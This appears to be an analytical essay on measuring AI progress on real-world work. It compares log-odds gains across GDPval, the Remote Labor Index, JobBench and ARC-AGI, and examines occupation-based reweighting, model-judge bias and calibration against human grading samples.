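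*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test based on the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, such as graphic design and planning research. Epoch holds the models to the standard it expects of its employees. In October 2026, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Earlier in the year, AI had failed every task when Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job. The two tests are too different to give a rate of progress, and one research organisation can't represent the whole labor market. GDPval is closer to a study in which workers grade AI on O\*NET tasks, because its graders work in the relevant occupations and its authors matched their tasks to O\*NET's lists. But its authors wrote the tasks themselves, so the tasks aren't a random sample from O\*NET.

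### Comparing the speeds

The leading GDPval score rose from 47.6% to 83% between models released seven months apart, or about 61 points a year. The leading Remote Labor Index score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months, or about 18 points a year. These rates aren't comparable, because scores near zero tend to move slowly even when models improve quickly.

The ECI's equation suggests a fairer comparison. If a score s equals σ(α(C − D)), then

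ln(s / (1 − s)) = α(C − D).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. When capability C rises steadily, so do the log-odds, and the benchmark's difficulty D doesn't affect the rate. For RLI, the log-odds rose from −3.66 to −1.67, a gain of 1.99 in nine months, or 2.7 a year.

The ECI's trend of 14 points a year gives a rough standard for automatically scored benchmarks. Multiplying it by the slopes quoted earlier gives log-odds gains of 1.1 a year for WeirdML and 2.9 for the original ARC-AGI. The newer ARC-AGI-3 requires models to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best model scored 0.5% when the test launched in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup.

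| Benchmark | Grader | Change in score | Log-odds gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Human experts | 47.6% to 83% in 7 months | 2.9 |
| RLI | Human evaluators | 2.5% to 15.8% in 9 months | 2.7 |
| JobBench, Claude models | Model with a rubric | 21.9% to 45.9% in 11 months | 1.2 |
| WeirdML, at the ECI's trend | Program | Calculated from its slope | 1.1 |
| ARC-AGI, at the ECI's trend | Program | Calculated from its slope | 2.9 |
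| ARC-AGI-3 | Program | 0.5% to 62.7% in 6 months | 11.6 |

On this scale, GDPval and RLI improved at almost the same rate, despite their very different scores. Both kept pace with ARC-AGI, the faster of the two ECI benchmarks. This is evidence against the idea that work judged by people improves much more slowly than work checked by programs.

It isn't strong evidence, though. With only six successes at the start, RLI's rate could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 3.8 a year from chance alone, and the better working conditions account for some of the gain. The log-odds also depend on α, and therefore on how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. ARC-AGI-3 improved about four times as fast as either human-judged benchmark, but its rate is especially uncertain because it started so close to zero, and its scores depend heavily on the setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*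 reports that the same model scored 99.9% with software that lets it keep its earlier reasoning.

GDPval scores also drift upward slightly as the tasks age. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025. A later model with web access can look up what happened, which probably makes the task easier.

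### Work that fits in a folder

Human judges let a benchmark include more kinds of work, but the work must still produce something they can judge. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, on extensive unwritten knowledge, on personal data or on a company's own software. Its prompts supply the full context, and the model gets one attempt, with no chance to ask questions. The Remote Labor Index leaves out tutoring, project management and other work that involves clients or a team. For JobBench, Li and colleagues kept only tasks that can be done digitally and evaluated.

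Unusually, RLI's filter also removes work that programs can grade well, such as back-end code, because a person can't easily judge it in a web viewer. People can assess most of the remaining work by looking or listening. Models happened to be weak at that kind of work, so RLI's scores are probably lower than they would be for remote work as a whole. Conventional benchmarks favour work that programs can easily check, which probably biases their scores upward.

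These filters all leave out much the same work: supervising staff, calming an angry customer or finding out what a client really wants. The rates in the table therefore don't show how fast AI is improving at it. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that models matched experts on GDPval by early 2026, while AI's effects on the economy were still small. The missing work could be one reason, though companies also take time to adopt new tools.

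### When models replace the judges

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard, says human evaluation is slow and expensive enough to make frequent testing difficult. But for recent models, running the projects can cost more than judging them. Fable 5's budget of $150 per project allowed up to $36,000 for all 240 projects, while judging them at the original speed would cost about $7,000. Organising the reviews may be a bigger obstacle than paying for them.

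For GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis uses models instead of human reviewers to compare pairs of attempts at GDPval's 220 public tasks, then calculates Elo ratings from the results. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, the first version used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.2 led with 1428. By early June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 1890 on an Artificial Analysis leaderboard. If the scale stayed the same, Opus 4.8's work would win about 93% of comparisons with GPT-5.2's.

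Later scores are on different scales. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives Claude Opus 5 a rating of 1861 on version 2, but Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* lists it at 1730. The newer version uses a panel of judges and fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads version 2.1 with 1866. Because the scales differ, the similarity between that score and Opus 5's 1861 on version 2 doesn't mean that progress has stalled since June.

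Version 2 also allowed a rough comparison with people, because it set human experts' work at a score of about 1000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Opus 5's score of 1861 implies that it would beat the experts in more than 99% of comparisons. When human experts judged, GPT-5.4 won or tied 83% of comparisons. Opus 5 came out four months later and may be better, but the model judges may also overrate AI work. OpenAI's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed least with experts when it judged OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that models often favour their own responses.

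The Center for AI Safety tested more directly whether a model could replace RLI's human judges. It built an agent that opens both pieces of work in real applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted the agent's threshold until it matched the human pass rate for four earlier models, then applied it to two new ones:

| Models judged | Human pass rate | Model judge's pass rate |
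|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The model judge ranked the models almost as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But from the earlier models to Opus 4.8, the pass rate rose by 5 points when people graded and by about 16 when the judge did. The judge's pass rates were accurate for older models, yet its grading made progress look about three times as fast. The projects were the same, so this slope bias came from the grader alone. Its size is uncertain because people passed only 20 of Opus 4.8's projects.

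The researchers attribute the AI judge's errors to its poor computer skills. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted a realistic picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it. The new setup may have made the problem worse, because an AI critic had already reviewed the newer models' drafts, so the faults that remained were more likely to be ones an AI judge would also miss. Rerunning the older models with the critic would show how much of the error came from the setup and how much from the newer models.

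## Reweighting progress curves by occupation

Better graders wouldn't correct a lopsided mix of tasks. Pollsters have the same problem when too many respondents are retired or have degrees. They often correct it by post-stratification, which means dividing the population into groups, called cells, and weighting each cell's answers so that the mix matches the census. For benchmarks, occupations are an obvious choice of cell, because the US government publishes how many people work in each one and what they earn.

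### How the weights work

A cell's weight is its share of the target population divided by its share of the dataset. In the earlier example, programs can check 30% of the target work but 90% of the dataset:

| Cell | Share of target work | Share of dataset | Weight | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable work | 30% | 90% | 1/3 | 20 |
| Other work | 70% | 10% | 7 | 10 |

The weighted average is 0.9 × 1/3 × 20 + 0.1 × 7 × 10 = 13 points a year, which is the true rate. The unweighted average is 19.

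The correction makes the estimate noisier, because a few tasks now count for a lot. Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each task. Suppose the dataset has 100 tasks, 90 with a weight of 1/3 and 10 with a weight of 7. The weights add up to 100, and their squares add up to 500, so the effective sample is 100² / 500 = 20 tasks. The margin of error is √5, or about 2.2, times as wide as it would be for 100 equally weighted tasks.

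Adding more checkable tasks would hardly help. Even with an unlimited number of them, the effective sample would be only 10 / 0.7², or 20.4, because all the evidence about 70% of the work would still come from ten tasks. Adding ten of the less checkable tasks instead would raise it to 39.

These figures assume that tasks are independent, but in practice they often come in clusters. The 615 questions in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* come from 238 business-school cases, about 2.6 per case, and scores on questions from the same case have a correlation of 0.22. Before any weighting, the 615 questions are therefore equivalent to roughly 450 independent ones.

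The weights also have to be applied to measured gains, such as percentage points of success a year. Giving judged benchmarks more weight inside the ECI's fit wouldn't have the same effect, because the fitted slopes absorb differences in how fast scores rise on each benchmark.

### Work that nobody has tested

Multiplying zero tasks by a large weight still gives zero tasks. If a cell is empty, researchers can only set limits on the answer. Suppose 40% of the target work is untested and models gain an average of 15 points a year on the other 60%. If the gain on the untested part is somewhere between 0 and 20, the true rate lies between

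0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 and 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 20 = 17 points a year.

Reweighting only the tested work would give 15, which assumes that models improve just as fast on the rest. More tests of the same 60% can't narrow the range. The limits also depend on how fast models are assumed to improve on the untested work. If they could improve by 30 points a year there, the upper limit would rise to 21.

An early attempt to link AI progress to occupations shows how much this can matter. Felten, Raj and Seamans (2018), in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities*, used advances between 2010 and 2015 to estimate which jobs AI had changed most. A working draft, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2017), in *Linking Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Skills, Occupations, and Industries*, sets out the steps:

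1. Take benchmark results in 16 categories, such as image recognition and translation, from a collection kept by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.
2. Estimate how fast the error rate fell in each category, on a logarithmic scale.
3. Link the categories to 52 human abilities in O\*NET, using judgments from computer science PhD students and the researchers themselves.
4. Score each occupation by adding up progress on the abilities it uses, weighted by how important and prevalent they are in the job.

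They then weighted the occupations by employment to score industries. So almost a decade ago, they had most of what is needed to build a reweighted progress curve.

But when the Foundation had little or no data on a category, Felten and colleagues set its rate of progress to zero. Seven of the 16 categories have a rate of zero, including conversation, automated hacking and writing computer programs from specifications. The average rate across all 16 is 0.066. If the true rates for those seven were anywhere between zero and the fastest measured rate, 0.271 for real-time video games, the average would be between 0.066 and 0.184.

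The ranking of jobs was probably less accurate as well. Pilots, physicists and surgeons came out as the most affected, while telemarketers, whose work is mostly talking, came second from last. As a check, Felten and colleagues compared the scores with the government's plans to update its definitions of occupations. The correlation was statistically significant but only 0.07, so the scores explained about 0.5% of the variation. *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023) uses a later version of the measure, with 10 AI applications and a crowdsourced table linking them to the same 52 abilities.

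In *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (2021), Tolan, Pesole and colleagues used a much larger collection of 328 benchmarks. They didn't use rates of progress, which they thought weren't comparable because benchmarks use different metrics and scores can jump suddenly. Instead, they counted how often documents in an archive of AI news and research mentioned each benchmark. They linked the benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, the abilities to 59 work tasks, and the tasks to 119 occupations.

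Most occupations rely heavily on abilities for dealing with people, but this measure shows almost no research activity on social interaction, perhaps because few suitable benchmarks existed. The team also found relatively little activity on navigation, and noted that robotics benchmarks are harder to build and maintain.

In the bias formula, research activity is also closer to p, a task's chance of entering the dataset, than to r, its rate of improvement. If researchers write more papers about benchmarks that are cheap to run, weighting by activity brings back the selection that the occupational weights were meant to remove. Tolan and colleagues acknowledge that activity isn't progress, but they expect it to lead to some progress.

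Filling every cell with tests that are easy to grade isn't a safe solution either. In *The AI Skills Shift*, Jadhav and Danve (2026) wrote 263 text-based tasks to cover all 35 skills on O\*NET's separate skills list, and scored four models' answers with a program that checked for signs of completeness, depth and reasoning. The models averaged 53.2 on easy tasks and 61.0 on hard ones. Jadhav and Danve explain that the models wrote longer answers to harder tasks, and the program gave longer answers higher scores.

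### Easy tasks within each occupation

Reweighting gave the right answer in the first example because the tested tasks in each cell improved as fast as the cell as a whole. Now suppose that builders chose the most gradable of the hard-to-grade tasks, and that models gain 16 points a year on those but still only 10 on the whole cell. The reweighted estimate is

0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 16 = 17.2 points a year,

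against a true rate of 13. Without weights, the dataset would show 19.6, so the correction removes only 2.4 points of a 6.6-point bias.

The earlier formula gives the bias that remains. If cell c makes up a share W of the target work, and the subscript means that the calculation uses only tasks in that cell, then

remaining bias = Σ W_c × Cov_c(p, r) / E_c(p).

Post-stratification removes the bias that comes from differences between cells, but bias remains if, within a cell, models improve faster or slower on tasks that are easier to grade. Good cells therefore group tasks that are about equally easy to grade, or on which models improve equally fast.

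Occupations don't seem to separate easily graded tasks from other tasks very well. Every job has some work that a program could check and some that it couldn't. On Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's scale of how feasible it is to train AI on a task, computing and office support had nearly the same average. Moving weight from one to the other would barely change the average feasibility of the tasks in an index, so it couldn't remove much bias from easy grading. Weighting tasks by their importance within an occupation makes even less difference, since occupations' scores with and without those weights correlate at 0.9995.

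Management would get a large weight despite narrow evidence. With the job shares and example counts from Wang and colleagues' mapping of agent benchmarks, each management example would count about 27 times as much as a computing one. If most of those examples are reports and budgets, progress in report writing would be counted as progress in hiring, negotiation and everything else managers do.

This evidence can be thin, as in the study of business disciplines. The study uses rubrics written from instructors' solutions to business-school cases and labels each question with the O\*NET activities it involves. An occupation's score is the average on questions that involve its activities. Only 29 of O\*NET's more than 300 intermediate activities have at least three questions.

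| Occupation | Average score | Relevant activities covered |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 84% | 7 of 14 |
| Chief executive | 87% | 3 of 7 |
| Human resources manager | 91% | 2 of 10 |
| Operations research analyst | 97% | 2 of 13 |
| Market research analyst | 93% | 1 of 11 |

For 35 occupations, the questions cover less than a third of the relevant activities. Purchasing agents, actuarial analysts and market research analysts all have a score of 93%, based on 13 questions about a single activity, and these are probably the same 13 questions. If so, an average weighted by employment would count them once for each occupation, as if they were separate evidence. The authors do advise readers to check the coverage alongside each score.

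Some measures make the selection worse by raising the scores of tasks that are easy to test. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) combines results from benchmarks such as MMLU and SWE-bench with O\*NET's ratings of the abilities each job needs, then raises the scores of tasks, such as data entry, that closely match existing benchmarks.

A researcher could reduce bias within cells by making them smaller, dividing each occupation into tasks that are easy, moderately hard and very hard to grade. But 23 job families with three levels each make 69 cells. Many of the hardest to grade would be empty or have only one or two tasks, whose enormous weights would make the results noisy.

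### Which work should count?

Even with perfect data, the right weights depend on what the curve is for. Employment weights help estimate how many workers AI might affect, and pay weights help estimate the value of their work. Someone who wants to know what software agents could do might count only digital work. For a forecast of how much AI will speed up AI research, only the tasks of a few thousand researchers and engineers matter, and the heavy emphasis on code may be about right.

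The JobBench gains between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.7, which were 18 points on computing tasks, 24 on management and 32 on office administration, show how much this choice can matter. Here is the average gain under different weights:

| Weights | Computing | Management | Office work | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 18 points |
| Examples in 43 agent benchmarks | 69% | 5% | 26% | 22 points |
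| US jobs | 15% | 32% | 53% | 27 points |

In this case, the usual mix of benchmark tasks understates progress across jobs, whereas people usually fear that it overstates it. Each group has so few tasks that the differences could easily be due to chance, but they still show that nobody can assume which way reweighting will move a curve.

Physical work matters even more. If 60% of all work is physical and language models make no progress on it, a gain of 13 points a year on the other 40% becomes 5.2 points a year overall. Both figures would be correct, the first for non-physical work and the second for all work. Wang and colleagues account for this by estimating the digital share of each occupation.

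The weights should also stay fixed over the period the curve covers. Otherwise an updated survey of jobs could move the average even if no model had improved, just as replacing old benchmarks can. Statistical agencies handle a similar problem in price indices by tracking the price of a fixed basket of goods.

*Who Uses AI?* (2026) reweights a measure of AI use, rather than ability, by occupation. Records of chatbot conversations overrepresent some occupations, so the study rescales each one from its share of the platform to its share of the workforce. The original and reweighted measures have a correlation of 0.78, but statistical assistants fall 340 places in the ranking and customer service representatives rise 145. The new top three are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers.

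Part of that movement comes from the weights themselves. If a measure consists only of each occupation's share of conversations, multiplying it by employment share over conversation share cancels the conversation share and leaves only employment. Large occupations then rank highest regardless of what people use AI for. A reweighted progress curve has less of this problem because the weights multiply a separately measured rate of improvement.

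### The closest thing to a reweighted trend

Neither Epoch AI nor Artificial Analysis appears to publish a composite trend reweighted by occupation. The studies that link AI to O\*NET don't provide one either, though a less prominent study may. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of AI exposure measures, describes an index by Dominski and Lee that scores occupations at five stages of AI capability, from narrow machine learning to agents. The index gives a series of steps but doesn't combine benchmark results. The OECD has also mapped its own indicators of AI capability to occupations, in a 2026 paper that *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) lists in its references.

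The best substitute so far doesn't use existing benchmarks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) started from O\*NET's task list and kept the tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They collected 12,078 realistic examples of 6,648 tasks and had five of 41 models complete each example. People with experience of the work then rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more means that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

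On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Across tasks of different lengths, the gain was between 7.9 and 10 percentage points a year.

The headline results don't seem to use employment weights. Across all models and tasks, 60.0% of answers were good enough to use, which is also the average of the job families' success rates weighted by number of ratings. The mix of job families is still much closer to the labor market than the mix in agent benchmarks. Computing supplied 9.5% of the ratings, management 10.7% and office support 9.3%.

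The published success rates are enough to try the correction on five job families: computing, office support, management, legal work, and architecture and engineering. The average success rate is 57.8% when weighted by the benchmark shares given earlier and 59.4% when weighted by shares of US jobs. Switching from the computing-heavy benchmark mix to the employment mix raises the average by less than two percentage points, because models did about as well at management as at computing and only somewhat better at office work.

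Reweighting would probably not change the slope much either. Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by similar amounts in most job families, with a few exceptions. If that is right, the differences between occupations in JobBench may be mostly noise, and occupation is a poor variable for correcting a progress curve. Benchmarks could still be biased. Programs don't grade any of these answers, so there could be differences between checkable and other work within every job family.

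The measured rate of improvement on this work depends heavily on the unit used. Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task models can complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's usual estimates. But success barely falls as their tasks get longer. A tenfold increase in length lowers the log-odds of success by only 0.27, compared with 1.08 in their similar analysis of METR's data. When the slope relating success to length is this flat, a small rise in success greatly increases the length of task models can complete at a given rate. With METR's steeper slope, the same rise would give a doubling time of about 10.8 months. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

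In log-odds, the gain is about 0.36 a year. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index gained about eight times as much. Some of that difference could come from random disagreement among the raters and from the wide variety of tasks, both of which flatten a curve. The models also had to answer in at most 700 words, couldn't open or edit files, and got all the necessary information in the prompt. The newest models in the trend date from 2025.

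This is a broad sample of written work that fits in a prompt, but some cells are still empty. For example, tasks that need repeated conversations are mostly missing.

### Weighting by ease of grading

If benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, the most direct correction is to form the cells by gradability, as in the first example. That calculation needed only the share of checkable work in the target population, an assumed 30%.

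Nobody has measured that share well, though the verification part of Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's ratings could provide a rough estimate. If gains were 20 points a year on checkable work and 10 on the rest, every 10 percentage points of error in the share would change the estimated overall gain by 1 point a year.

Researchers also need to know whether the cells improve at different speeds. The study of business disciplines offers a limited test, because it ran four OpenAI models spanning about two years, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.4, on the same questions with the same grader.

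| Scoring rule | All questions | Gain on numerical questions | Gain on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rubric criteria met | 63.9% to 87.2% | 29.0 points | 20.8 points |
| Share of answers that meet every criterion | 13.2% to 47.6% | 30.4 points | 36.2 points |

Scores on numerical questions, whose answers are usually easy to check, rose faster than scores on non-numerical questions under one scoring rule and more slowly under the other. Partial-credit scores were approaching their maximum by the end, which may have limited the measured gains on non-numerical questions. A correction based on the first row would lower the progress curve, and one based on the second would raise it. All the questions have reference solutions, so even the non-numerical ones are easier to grade than much real work.

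### Calibrating cheap scores with a human sample

Another approach keeps the cheap scores and has people check a random sample of them. The estimate is

average cheap score on all tasks + average of (human score − cheap score) on the sample.

Suppose a model grader passes 60% of 2,000 attempts. People grade a random 200 of those attempts and pass 48%, while the model grader passes 61% of the same 200. The correction is −13 points, so the estimate is 47%. Unlike post-stratification, this method doesn't require guessing which features of a task make the model grader wrong.

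If people and the grader disagree on 20% of attempts, adding the grader's cheap scores to the 200 human grades reduces the standard error of this estimate only from 3.5 points to about 3.1. Calibration saves a lot of money only when the grader agrees closely with people on individual tasks.

A progress curve needs the correction at more than one date, because a model judge's bias can change as new models are released. The model judge for the Remote Labor Index matched the human pass rate for earlier models after calibration, then passed more than twice as many of Claude Opus 4.8's projects as people did. With 200 human grades at each of two dates a year apart, the standard error of the yearly gain is about 4.4 points, too large to reliably detect a 6-point bias in that gain. Reducing it to 2 points would take around 1,000 grades per date. If three people spent 11.4 minutes each on every grade,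 as in the Remote Labor Index, each date would take 570 hours, or $28,500 at $50 an hour.

Existing checks are much smaller. In the study of business disciplines, three people with experience of grading business-school work wrote their own rubrics and scored answers before they saw the automatic results. The published comparison covers the ten answers that all three had judged, and the rank correlation between automatic and human scores was 0.54. The study also used three model graders to score every answer. These graders ranked the models in the same order, but their scores on individual questions had an average correlation of only about 0.61. Their agreement supports the ranking of the models, but it can't be used to estimate how the gap between human and automatic scores changes over time.

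The source of the sample matters as much as its size. If people check 1,000 random attempts from existing benchmarks, they correct the grader's mistakes but learn nothing about the missing tasks. A sample from O\*NET's full task list would address both problems. Researchers could draw tasks in proportion to employment or pay, so that no task needed a weight of 7, and use human grades alone where no automatic score existed. Mertens and colleagues have shown that collecting tens of thousands of human ratings is feasible, at least for short written answers.

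### Separate curves

Researchers could also publish a separate curve for each of the two kinds of work. Readers would see gains of 20 points a year for checkable work and 10 for judged work, and could apply their own weights. In a software company, where checkable tasks might make up 80% of the work, the combined rate would be 18 points a year instead of 13.

Separate curves need a common unit, so they can't use domain indices built from the ECI's general fit. They could use success rates on fixed sets of tasks, if the scores stayed well away from 0% and 100%, or time horizons, if human times were measured the same way for each curve. The judged curve would have wider error bars because it would have fewer tasks, but a single reweighted number has the same uncertainty and makes it harder to see. The table could list untested work on a third line, with its estimated share of all work and no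 score.
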